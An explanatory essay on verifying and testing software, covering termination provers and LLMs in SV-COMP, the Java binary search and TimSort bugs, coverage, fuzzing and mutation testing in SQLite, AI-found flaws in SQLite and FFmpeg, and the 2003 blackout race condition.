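If `x` and `y` both start at 1, `x` takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on. As in the Busy Beaver work, the proof that the loop can run forever uses a set of states, here all those in which `x` is greater than 0 and `y` is at least 0. Adding `y` can't make `x` smaller, so a round that starts in this set also finishes in it. The loop doesn't end anywhere in the set, so any run that enters it continues forever. For negative `y`, `x` is a ranking function and the loop ends. Together the two arguments show whether the loop ends for every input.

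### How termination provers did in 2026

Automatic termination provers search for both kinds of argument. No such tool can succeed on every program, because halting is undecidable, so the useful question is how often they succeed on programs like those people write. The Competition on Software Verification has a category for this. In SV-COMP (2026), it contained 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 always stop and 800 run forever on at least one input. Each tool had the competition's usual 15 minutes of processor time per program, and 15 gigabytes of memory. Beyer and Strejček report these results for the three best tools:

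| Tool | Solved | Right, but witness unconfirmed | Wrong | Unsolved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 162 | 1 | 203 | 3,368 |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 (73%) | 5 | 0 | 583 | 2,616 |
| AProVE | 1,011 (47%) | 42 | 0 | 1,093 | 2,077 |

PROTON's one error was to report that a program could run forever when it always stops. None of the three tools wrongly reported that a program always stops.

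In the competition, a tool that reports "runs forever" earns nothing unless it supplies a witness and a separate program confirms the witness. The judges compare "always stops" verdicts only with the expected answers. Beyer and Strejček explain that the newest witness format can express evidence of termination, but very few validators can handle it yet.

PROTON looks for repeated loop states, which prove that a program runs forever, and otherwise relies on "high-confidence" checks that the program stops (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026, *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*). A high-confidence check is weaker than a ranking function, although PROTON never wrongly reported "always stops" on these 2,146 programs. Sultan and colleagues also note that tools in the competition typically target small, self-contained programs, so an 83 percent success rate doesn't carry over to large software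 projects.

### When a guess pays

The competition's scoring, described earlier, discourages guessing. Here, answering "always stops" earns 2 points if right and loses 32 if wrong, answering "runs forever" earns 1 or loses 16, and answering "unknown" scores 0.

Suppose a tool believes with probability p that a program always stops. Its expected score for saying so is

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32,

which is above zero only if p is greater than 32/34, or about 94.1 percent. At 90 percent confidence the tool would lose 1.4 points on average, so it should answer "unknown". For "runs forever" with a witness that is sure to pass, the expected score is p − 16(1 − p), and the threshold is 16/17, again about 94.1 percent. The thresholds agree because a wrong answer costs sixteen times what a right one earns in both cases. The same rule in training would give a language model a reason to answer "unknown"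 when it is unsure.

The threshold rises if the witness might fail. A model whose witnesses pass 41 percent of the time when its verdict is right earns an average of 0.41 points for a correct "runs forever", so it would need to be about 97.5 percent sure before answering.

The results of Graves-CPA, an older tool that no team now maintains, show how much a few errors can lower a total score. It scored 1,507 on the largest group of termination tasks and 170 on another. On a group of 34 tasks about the fixed-size arithmetic of real processors, it scored −115, which requires at least four wrong verdicts. Each group counts equally regardless of size, so Graves-CPA finished with −994 overall, the only negative total among the 25 tools in the category.

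### Language models on the same kind of program

Sultan and colleagues gave language models all 2,328 programs from the competition's 2025 termination category and used the competition's scoring. The models received each program's C code and had to determine whether the program always stops. If a model's answer was "runs forever", it also had to produce a witness, a graph of program states containing a cycle, which UAutomizer then checked.

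The researchers collected 20 answers per program. For the main comparison, they drew ten at random, ignored any "unknown", and accepted a verdict only if the rest agreed. Otherwise they counted the answer as "unknown". GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, which would have put them behind PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer in that year's competition.

Requiring agreement helped the weaker models most. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 225 when it gave one answer per program and 2,895 when ten answers had to agree. Its ten answers disagreed on 23 percent of programs, and answering "unknown" for those programs avoided many large penalties. Agreement can't remove every error, because a model may make the same mistake in all ten answers.

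The models were much better at giving correct verdicts than at producing valid witnesses. The published rates imply that GPT-5 correctly flagged about 98 percent of the programs that run forever, and that about 97 percent of its "runs forever" verdicts were right. But only 41.4 percent of its correct "runs forever" verdicts came with a valid witness, compared with 40.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Formatting errors explain little of this. GPT-5 made none, so its witnesses failed because the graphs didn't describe a possible infinite run.

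An invalid witness doesn't show that the model was guessing. PROTON also had 162 correct verdicts without a confirmed witness in 2026. Only "runs forever" verdicts require a witness, so all 162 must have been of that kind, and they made up at least a fifth of PROTON's correct "runs forever" verdicts. The format may also be an obstacle. On 40 short programs, Sultan and colleagues asked models for the exact condition on the inputs under which the program runs forever. For the loop `x = x + y` above, that would be "`x` is greater than 0 and `y` is at least 0". Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct condition in 87 percent of attempts and a correct graph in 80 percent. Its graphs were far more reliable on these short programs than in the full set. On 40 programs whose conditions involve squares or products, its success rate with conditions fell to 77 percent.

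Someone who receives only the verdict has to trust the model, but a valid witness removes that need because a program can use it to check the infinite run in under a second.

The competition's programs are public, so the models may have been trained on them. Sultan and colleagues found that renaming functions and variables did not change the results, which is some evidence against memorization. They left stronger tests, such as rewriting the programs without changing what they do, to later work. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads. Both leading models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

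## Is it right for every input? Java's binary search and TimSort

A program that always stops can still crash or return a wrong answer on some inputs. Two methods in the standard library of the programming language Java had this problem for years. One searches a sorted array (a numbered sequence of values) for an item, and the other sorts an array. The search failed only on arrays of more than a billion elements. The sort could fail on much smaller arrays, but only if the elements were in a very unusual order.

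### A sum that doesn't fit in 32 bits

Binary search looks at the middle element of a sorted array and discards the half that can't contain the item. It then does the same with the remaining half, and so on. Translated into Python, Java's version reads:

```python
def search(a, key):
    low, high = 0, len(a) - 1
    while low <= high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if a[mid] < key:
            low = mid + 1
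        elif a[mid] > key:
            high = mid - 1
        else:
            return mid
    return -(low + 1)    # not found
```

The Python translation is correct, but the Java original had a bug because Java's standard integers have 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. Python's integers can be as large as memory allows. In Java, a sum above the limit wraps around to the negative end of the range, which amounts to subtracting 2^32 (4,294,967,296) from it.

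A bug report kept by OpenJDK (2004), the open-source project that develops Java, includes a program that triggers the fault. It searches for the value 1 in an array of 1.1 billion elements, all of them 0 except the last. `high` stays at 1,099,999,999 while `low` moves up:

| Round | `low` | `low + high` | `mid` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
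| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | −2,129,342,297 | −1,064,671,149 |

In the sixth round the true sum is 2,165,624,999, which is too large. Java tried to read element number −1,064,671,149 and crashed, with that number in the error message.

Joshua Bloch, who had written Java's version, made the fault widely known two years later. In *Extra, Extra* (2006), he reported that it had been in the library for about nine years. One of his repairs is to calculate `low + (high - low) / 2`, which gives the same midpoint without producing a number greater than `high`. His first repair for C was wrong because it still added two signed numbers, and the C standard doesn't define the result if such a sum overflows. A reader pointed this out in 2008.

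### A proof about different integers

The binary search in Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* had the same fault, although Bentley had tested it and proved it correct. The usual proof shows that if the item is in the array, it always lies between positions `low` and `high`. One step relies on `mid` also lying between them, because the average of two numbers is never outside their range. This is true of mathematical integers, which have no upper limit, but not of a 32-bit calculation that wraps around.

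The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM, quotes Bentley himself as calling the proof unfinished by some standards and asking how one would prove that no overflow occurs.

A prover can catch the overflow if someone states the largest allowed integer. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) proved 21 versions of binary search correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. Dafny rejected the version with the overflow, but only because Dasdan had added an assertion that `low + high` is at most 2,147,483,647. Dafny's own integers are unbounded, so the proof would have succeeded without that assertion. Dasdan points out that Python's library still uses `low + high`, which is harmless there, but a programmer who copies the line into Java or C brings back the overflow.

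### The rule that TimSort didn't keep

TimSort is Java's standard method for sorting arrays of objects. Tim Peters designed it for Python in 2002, and Android uses it too. TimSort divides the array into *runs*, stretches that are already in order, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the runs in a small separate array, adding each new length at the end. When it merges two neighboring runs, it replaces their lengths with the sum.

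The merging is supposed to keep each run throughout the list longer than the next one, and longer than the next two together. If this rule holds, the lengths grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) when read from the end of the list, so a few dozen runs are enough to fill even the largest Java array. Java's programmers relied on this rule and reserved at most 40 places for the lengths.

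However, the code checked the rule only for the last three lengths. Suppose an array of 256 elements consists of runs of length 111, 75, 24, 20 and 26. When the code adds the last run, the rule fails because 24 is not greater than 20 + 26. The code merges the runs of 24 and 20, leaving 111, 75, 44 and 26. The last three lengths now satisfy the rule, since 75 is greater than 44 + 26 and 44 is greater than 26, so the merging stops. But the code doesn't check the first three lengths, which break the rule because 111 is less than 75 + 44.

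Java still sorts this array correctly, because it has plenty of room for four lengths. A crash requires many such violations. A research team found the fault while trying to prove TimSort correct with KeY, a verification tool for Java. De Gouw and de Boer explain that the team couldn't prove that checking three lengths was enough, and a closer look showed that it wasn't. The team then wrote a generator for arrays with many runs that are too short. One of these arrays, with 67,108,864 elements, needed 41 places for its run lengths, but Java had reserved only 40, so the sort crashed.

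Their repair checks the last four lengths instead of three. This is enough because a merge changes only lengths near the end of the list, so it can't break the rule further back. They proved in KeY that the repaired code restores the rule for the whole list and never runs out of room to store the lengths. The proof took more than two million steps, several thousand of them done by hand. The two long methods that do the merging were too complex for KeY, so the proof rules out this crash but doesn't show that the output is sorted.

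### Two repairs without a sound proof

An earlier bug report, OpenJDK's *Sort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException*, had identified the missing check. It suggested either adding the check or reserving more places, and warned that it would be hard to prove how many places were enough. Java's maintainers reserved more places, going from 19 to 24 for medium-sized arrays. With 19, the sort could crash on an array of only 65,536 elements.

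When the report about the 67-million-element array arrived, OpenJDK's developers increased the number of places for the largest arrays from 40 to 49. In the review thread, OpenJDK's *8072909* (2015), one reviewer asked where the 49 came from and how anyone knew it was big enough. The number rested on a lemma that the research team had proved by hand, which states that two neighboring lengths can never both break the rule. Auger, Jugé and colleagues (2018), in *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort*, found an error in that proof and showed that nine runs, of lengths 109, 83, 25, 16, 8, 7, 26, 2 and 27, refute the lemma. They also built an array that needs 50 places and crashes the repaired Java. OpenJDK lists the fault as fixed in Java 11.0.1 and 12. The false lemma did not affect Python, which had adopted the four-length check that the research team had verified with KeY.

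Java's other sorting method, dual-pivot quicksort, has been proved correct. *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* (2017) gives the proof, but also reports that an invariant stated in the code's comments doesn't hold. Comments can therefore be wrong even when the code is correct, and testing the code wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### How long it takes to try every input

Trying every input would settle such claims without a proof, and this is sometimes practical. A function that takes one 32-bit number has 2^32 possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. A computer running a billion tests per second can try them all in about 4 seconds. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take the same computer about 585 years.

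The midpoint calculation takes two 32-bit numbers. A tester could leave out negative numbers and pairs in which `low` is greater than `high`, but testing the rest would still take 73 years. A list of ten 32-bit numbers has about 10^96 possible values, so testers have to choose a sample of inputs even for sorting very short lists.

### What 3,000 passing tests show

If a tester draws inputs at random and the program passes every test, a simple calculation puts an upper limit on how often it fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs. One random test passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent tests all pass with probability

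(1 − p)^n.

Now find the value of p at which this probability is 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is called the *rule of three*. After 3,000 passes and no failures, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the program fails on at most 0.1 percent of inputs. "95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than 0.1 percent, 3,000 straight passes would have had less than a 5 percent chance. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester needs three million passes.

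The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a tester runs Java's old binary search on 3,000 random arrays of up to a million elements, it passes every time. The failure rate for such arrays is zero, because the sum never gets near the 32-bit maximum. But no number of these tests can show whether the search works on arrays with more than a billion elements.

The same line of code fails at very different rates when inputs are drawn in other ways. If a tester picks `low` and `high` at random from all valid pairs of 32-bit numbers, about half the sums overflow, so a handful of tests would expose the fault. In an array of 1.1 billion different elements, the search fails for one element in 32, those from position 1,065,625,000 onward. The shortest array on which it can fail has 2^30 + 1 elements, and there it fails only for the last element, so a random choice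 would miss it almost every time. Bloch gives the shortest length as 2^30, but at that length the largest possible sum still fits.

### Failure rates too low to measure

Even with the right distribution, this kind of testing is too slow to confirm very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider systems such as aircraft controls, for which designers may require a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a failure to 114 years. By the rule of three, 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as much testing, with no failures.

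Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to predict a program's reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs. When they applied this method to experimental data, it predicted that one program would need 23 bug fixes to meet the requirement, and that finding the last of these bugs would take 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and choose each output by a vote among the versions. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that showing that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as before.

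They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in tests. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring a program's reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

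### Finding faults with well-chosen tests

Butler and Finelli's argument is about measuring how rarely a program fails. Finding a fault can take much less testing, because one failing input is enough to reveal it, and testers can look where faults are likely.

*Boundary-value testing* uses inputs at or just beyond a limit, such as the largest number that fits in 32 bits. Java's library includes two such tests for the binary search fault. The array test, *Big.java* (Buchholz, 2006), needs at least 1.6 gigabytes of memory to run properly, so by default it uses only 1,071 elements, a size at which the fault cannot occur. The list test, *BigBinarySearch.java* (Buchholz, 2006), uses a fake list with a nominal length of 1,073,741,871 that stores only four values, so it tests the real limit with almost no memory.

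*Small-scope testing* tries all inputs up to a small size, on the assumption that most faults show up in some small example. If the midpoint calculation used 8-bit numbers, which end at 127, there would be only 8,256 valid pairs, and 4,096 of them would overflow. TimSort's fault also has a small example, the array of 256 elements above. But the output for that array is still sorted, so the tester needs an assertion that checks the rule on run lengths to find the fault.

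*Property-based testing* checks a stated property on many automatically generated inputs. For a sorting function, the property might be that the output is in order and contains the same elements as the input. Whether the test finds a bug also depends on how the inputs are generated. Arrays of random values contain mostly very short runs, which Java extends to a common minimum length, so such arrays would rarely produce the uneven run lengths that break TimSort's rule. A generator that varied the run lengths would be much more likely to produce them.

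Language models can now write such tests, and several studies have measured how well. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had a model-based agent test 100 popular Python packages. On manual review, 56 percent of its bug reports were valid, and the rest wrongly flagged correct behavior. Of the 21 reports that scored highest on a ranking scheme, 86 percent were valid.

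In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried two such systems on ten programs, including compilers and databases. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. Older tools that generate random inputs for one kind of program still executed more of the code in the compilers and in the PostgreSQL database than the better of the two systems did.

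These studies count only the bugs that testers found. Planting known bugs lets researchers count the missed ones too. *PBT-Bench* (2026) does this with 100 problems from 40 Python libraries, and the best agent found 83 percent of the bugs. Different models missed different bugs, so pooling the results of eight models, each with two prompts, raised the share to 99.5 percent. But planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the 83 percent does not measure how often programs that pass the tests still fail.

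## Is every branch tested? SQLite and the limits of coverage

Testers who can't try every input can still make sure their tests run every part of the code. Few projects have done this as thoroughly as SQLite, a small database engine that most mobile phones and web browsers use to store data. Its tests take every branch in its core code in both directions. Even so, users, researchers and AI systems have found many faults in it, some more than ten years old.

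According to SQLite's own description of its testing, the project had 155,800 lines of source code as of May 2023 and 590 times as much test code, or about 92 million lines. One collection of tests, TH3, runs 2.4 million test instances to reach full coverage. Another sends 7.2 million queries to SQLite and four other database engines and compares the answers. Other tests simulate disk errors, power failures and memory shortages. When someone reports a bug, the developers don't consider it fixed until they have added a test that exposes it.

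### Lines, branches and conditions

An example adapted from SQLite's documentation shows how the common measures of coverage differ:

```python
if a > b and c != 25:
    d = d + 1
```

| Test | Values | `a > b` | `c != 25` | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 2, b = 1, c = 3 | true | true | `d` rises |
| 2 | a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 | false | true | `d` stays |
| 3 | a = 2, b = 1, c = 25 | true | false | `d` stays |

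Test 1 alone executes both lines, which gives full *line coverage*, also called statement coverage. *Branch coverage* requires the tests to take each branch in both directions. Tests 1 and 2 do this for the `if` as a whole, which many tools would accept as full branch coverage. SQLite's developers measure branches in the compiled machine code, where each of the two conditions has its own branch, so they need test 3 as well.

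*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 2 show this for `a > b`, because only that condition differs between them and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 show it for `c != 25`. If the programmer had left out `c != 25`, tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but test 3 would fail.

For conditions like these, SQLite's branch coverage and MC/DC require the same tests. They differ when a single instruction checks several settings, for example whether at least one of two options is on. Two tests can make that branch go both ways even if one of the options is never on. SQLite's developers mark such places in the code and check that their tests cover each option separately.

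The 100 percent figure excludes extensions such as full-text search. It also excludes defensive checks, which guard against situations that the developers believe can't occur. If the developers are right, no test can trigger these checks, so they replace the checks with fixed values when measuring coverage. The figure therefore depends partly on claims that no input can cause these situations. In most other test runs, the program stops with an error if one does occur.

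### Two faults that full coverage can miss

This function calculates the percentage for a progress bar:

```python
def percent_done(done, total):
    if done > total: done = total
    return 100 * done / total
```

Two tests, `percent_done(1, 4) == 25` and `percent_done(5, 4) == 100`, execute every line and take the branch both ways. Since the branch has only one condition, they also give full MC/DC. But `percent_done(0, 0)`, for a job with nothing to do, crashes because the function divides by zero. Both tests run the division, but neither passes zero as the second argument.

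Coverage also doesn't depend on whether a test checks the result. Suppose the programmer had written `100 * total / done` by mistake, so that `percent_done(1, 4)` returned 400. A test that makes the same two calls and checks only that the function doesn't crash would pass and still reach 100 percent coverage.

### What fuzzers found in SQLite

*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. SQLite's developers say fuzzing became effective only in 2014, with a tool called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). AFL records which way a program goes at each branch, keeps the inputs that lead to new behavior, and changes them further.

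The developers used the fuzzer AFL from 2015 to 2019. It mostly found assertions that failed in obscure circumstances, but also a fair number of crashes and a few wrong answers. Their current fuzzer changes the query and the database file together and tries about 500 million cases a day. Outside fuzzers still found faults after that. According to SQLite's *Recent News* (2026), a March 2023 release fixed several of them, the worst of which made SQLite read past the end of a block of memory.

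SQLite's developers believe that aiming for full MC/DC can make code more vulnerable to fuzzing. It discourages programmers from adding branches that no test can reach, but such a branch may stop a malicious input. So the developers now spend most of their testing time on fuzzing, while still maintaining 100 percent coverage.

### How one row can serve as a test oracle

A crash is easy to notice, but to recognize a wrong answer a tester needs an oracle, which is a way to determine the correct one. A randomly generated database query has no expected result written down in advance. Testers can run the query on several database engines and compare the results, but this helps only where the engines accept the same queries, and it misses any mistake they share.

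Rigger and Su (2020), in *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis*, found a way to know part of the right answer in advance. Their tool, SQLancer, works as follows:

1. It fills a database with random data and picks a row at random, the *pivot row*.
2. It generates a random search condition and calculates whether the condition is true for the pivot row.
3. If the condition is false, it puts `NOT` in front. If the result is `NULL`, the database language's value for "unknown", it adds `IS NULL`. The condition is now true for the pivot row.
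4. It asks the database for all rows that satisfy the condition. If the pivot row is missing from the answer, there is probably a bug.

SQLancer needs its own code to evaluate the condition in the second step, but this code can be simple because it handles only one row. It doesn't need the indexes and shortcuts that a database uses to search large tables quickly, and many of the bugs were in those indexes and shortcuts.

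In one example, a column contained the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and `NULL`, and the pivot row was the one with `NULL`. The condition was that the value `IS NOT 1`, which is true of `NULL` in SQLite. But SQLite left the row out because it used an index without `NULL` values, incorrectly treating `IS NOT 1` as if it ruled out `NULL`. The bug had been there since 2013, and SQLite's developers classified it as critical.

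In about three months, Rigger and Su found 99 bugs in three database engines, 65 of them in SQLite. Missing pivot rows revealed 46 of the SQLite bugs, and unexpected error messages 17. The other two caused crashes, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed 63 of the 65. The method also misses some kinds of bugs, such as a database returning the same row too many times.

SQLite's core already had 100 percent branch coverage and MC/DC at the time. SQLancer executed only 43.0 percent of SQLite's lines and 38.4 percent of its branches in a 24-hour run. It still found bugs by combining features and values in new ways and checking the answers. SQLite's developers note that many of the bugs Rigger found were in features they had not yet released, and that most were obscure corner cases, but they still regard them as real bugs.

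### What AI systems found

In October 2024, Big Sleep, an AI agent built by the security team Google Project Zero with Google DeepMind, found a memory fault in SQLite. Part of the code was written to take a column number, but SQLite also uses −1 there to mark a row's built-in identifier. Given −1, the code wrote to memory in front of an array (Google Project Zero, 2024). An assertion just above the faulty line checked for this mistake, but no test had used an input that made it fail. The fault was in an extension, so it doesn't count against the core's 100 percent coverage. The developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

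The query that triggers the fault is a single line, so the team tried to find it again with AFL, but AFL had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. The team concluded that code coverage was not a reliable guide for this fault, and that a fuzzer would find it quickly only by starting from an input very close to the one that triggers it.

By summer 2026, AI systems had become a major source of bug reports. SQLite's release notes for 26 June and 24 July both list fixes for problems "mostly coming from AIs" (SQLite, 2026). Many other AI-generated reports were of little use. In May, the developers opened a separate forum for bug reports so that ordinary users wouldn't have to wade through them (SQLite, 2026).

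Some faults were still found only in real use. In March 2026, SQLite's developers announced that they had just learned of a 15-year-old bug that could corrupt a database. It had damaged databases at the networking company Tailscale (2026), which could find no common factor between incidents and could not reproduce the bug artificially.

### The line that tests had executed five million times

Many browsers, phones and streaming services use the FFmpeg library to process video. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old security flaw in FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the flawed line of code five million times without exposing the flaw. That figure comes from Anthropic, but FFmpeg has thanked the company for working patches, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported.

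*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the flaw works. In the H.264 video format, each picture consists of one or more slices, and each slice consists of blocks of 16 × 16 pixels. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to. Each entry has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. At the start, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, which means "no slice yet".

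If a picture contains 65,536 slices, the last one is numbered 65,535, the same value as the marker. When the decoder processes a block at the edge of the picture, it can treat a missing neighbor as a real block in the same slice. It then writes outside the memory reserved for the picture data, and the program crashes.

Ordinary videos use only a few slices per picture. Each slice needs at least one block, and even a 4K picture has only 32,400 blocks, too few for 65,536 slices, so someone has to make a file deliberately to trigger the flaw. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because it would probably be difficult to turn into a working attack.

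Many wrong answers in SQLite went unnoticed because nobody had an oracle, a way to tell that they were wrong. FFmpeg's testers had one for memory errors, since standard tools can stop a program when it misuses memory. Their tests lacked only an input value that would trigger the error, as in the `percent_done` example.

### Does higher coverage find more faults?

These cases show that tests with full coverage can miss faults, but tests with higher coverage might still usually find more of them. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined this with 31,000 test suites for five large Java systems. They created each suite by drawing tests at random from those that came with the system. They planted small artificial faults in the code and counted how many each suite caught.

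Larger test suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more faults because they contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was only low to moderate. Stricter measures of coverage did not predict fault detection any better. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommended using coverage to find poorly tested code, but not as a target.

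Researchers disagree about whether to compare test suites of equal size. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that size is not a confounding factor to hold constant. Testers usually raise coverage by writing more tests, so a comparison at equal size leaves out much of the benefit of aiming for higher coverage.

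In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between the coverage a fuzzer achieved and the number of bugs it found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage didn't reliably give the same order as ranking them by bugs found.

A competition for automatic test generators shows a similar mismatch. Beyer (2026), in *Evaluating Tools for Automatic Software Testing*, reports the results of Test-Comp 2026, which compared 21 tools on C programs. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. In 14,322 tasks it had to execute as many branches as possible, and in 1,895 others it had to produce an input that reached a known bug. Here are four of the tools, with their scores as a share of the maximum:

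| Tool | Branch coverage | Known bugs |
|---|---|---|
| FuSeBMC | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| CoVeriTest | 49.5% | 45.0% |
| KLEE | 31.3% | 64.0% |
| PRTest | 31.0% | 17.5% |

FuSeBMC won both categories. KLEE and PRTest had almost the same score for coverage, but KLEE scored more than three times as high for finding bugs. PRTest generates inputs at random, while KLEE works out from the code which inputs lead down a given path. The comparison is rough because the two categories contain different sets of tasks and the scoring adjusts for the size of each group of programs.

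The bug tasks also make one part of testing easier than it is in practice, because the organizers had marked the faulty point in each program. A tool only had to reach that point and didn't need to recognize a wrong result.

### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* checks whether a program's tests fail when its code is wrong. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small change, such as `+` in place of `*`. It runs the tests on every mutant and counts how many mutants fail at least one test.

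If a mutant of `percent_done` replaces `100 * done` with `100 + done`, `percent_done(1, 4)` returns 25.25 instead of 25. The original tests catch this, but tests that check only for crashes don't. Mutation testing can therefore expose missing assertions that coverage doesn't.

Some mutants can't fail any test. If `done > total` becomes `done >= total`, the function runs differently only when the two numbers are equal, and then it replaces `done` with the same number. The survival of such a mutant is not evidence about the quality of the tests. By Rice's theorem, no tool can always recognize these mutants, because whether a program computes the same thing as the original is a semantic property.

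SQLite's developers use mutation testing on the compiled code. A script changes each branch instruction in turn so that the program either always jumps or never does, then checks that at least one test fails. Some branches only make SQLite faster, so removing them doesn't change its answers. The developers mark these branches by hand so that the script skips them.

Inozemtseva and Holmes used mutants to measure fault detection, so their study also depends on how well mutants stand in for real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared the two using 357 real faults from five Java programs. Tests that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after accounting for coverage. For 73 percent of the real faults, tests that exposed the fault also caught additional mutants.

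The remaining faults show that tests with a high mutation score can also miss bugs. The two original tests of `percent_done` catch all the usual mutants except the one that no test can catch, but they miss the crash when `total` is 0. The programmer forgot to handle that case, and small changes to the existing code don't reproduce that kind of mistake.

### Estimating what tests have not yet seen

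Statistics can help to estimate how much behavior the tests have missed. Suppose a fuzzer runs one million tests with independent random inputs and records the path each one takes through the program. It sees 3,000 different paths, 50 of them exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next test will take a new path is the number of paths seen once, divided by the number of tests:

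50 / 1,000,000 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

This works because the next test is in nearly the same position as a test picked at random from the million and compared with the others. Fifty of the million tests follow a path that no other test follows, so the probability of picking one of them is 50 in a million. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited Turing with the idea.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing by treating a program's behaviors like species that a biologist samples. A previously unseen failure is also a new behavior, provided the testers can recognize it, so the next test is no more likely to reveal such a failure than to reveal a new behavior of any kind. If all million tests passed, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit on the failure rate, three in a million with 95 percent confidence. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding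 whether to continue, because it shows how often the same fuzzer would still find something new.

Fuzzers like AFL build new inputs from earlier ones that led to new behavior, so their inputs aren't independent and their chance of reaching a particular fault can rise during a run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that simple estimates of the remaining risk are then much too low. A tester who relies on them may stop a run that would need to be many times longer to reach the desired level of risk.

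The estimate also applies only to the method that produced the inputs. SQLite's developers say that Google's fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz no longer finds old bugs in SQLite, but other methods have continued to find them. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview on about a thousand open-source projects that OSS-Fuzz tests, once for each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. The model produced 595 crashes in the two least severe categories, and on ten fully patched targets it took complete control of what the program executed.

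## Is it safe with several threads? The 2003 blackout alarm failure

Fuzzers and most other testing tools look for an input that makes a program fail. When parts of a program run at the same time, the right input may not be enough to trigger the failure, because the result can also depend on which part acts first. A fault of this kind silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room on 14 August 2003, during the early stages of a blackout that cut off electricity to 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

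### Two processes and one data structure

The control room belonged to the utility FirstEnergy, which monitored its power lines with General Electric's XA/21 system. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, says the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. A backup server took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08. Its startup checks showed all the expected processes running, but the alarms were still frozen. The technicians learned this only at 15:42, from a control room operator. By then three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and shut down.

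GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). CRN's *Software Bug Blamed For Blackout Alarm Failure*, citing FirstEnergy, gives a later date, the end of October. The engineers searched about a million lines of code and had to add delays to the system to reproduce the failure. A coding error let two processes write to the same data structure at once, which could happen only within a window of a few milliseconds. This corrupted the data and sent the alarm software into an infinite loop. Programmers call this kind of fault a *race condition* because the result depends on the timing of events that the program doesn't control.

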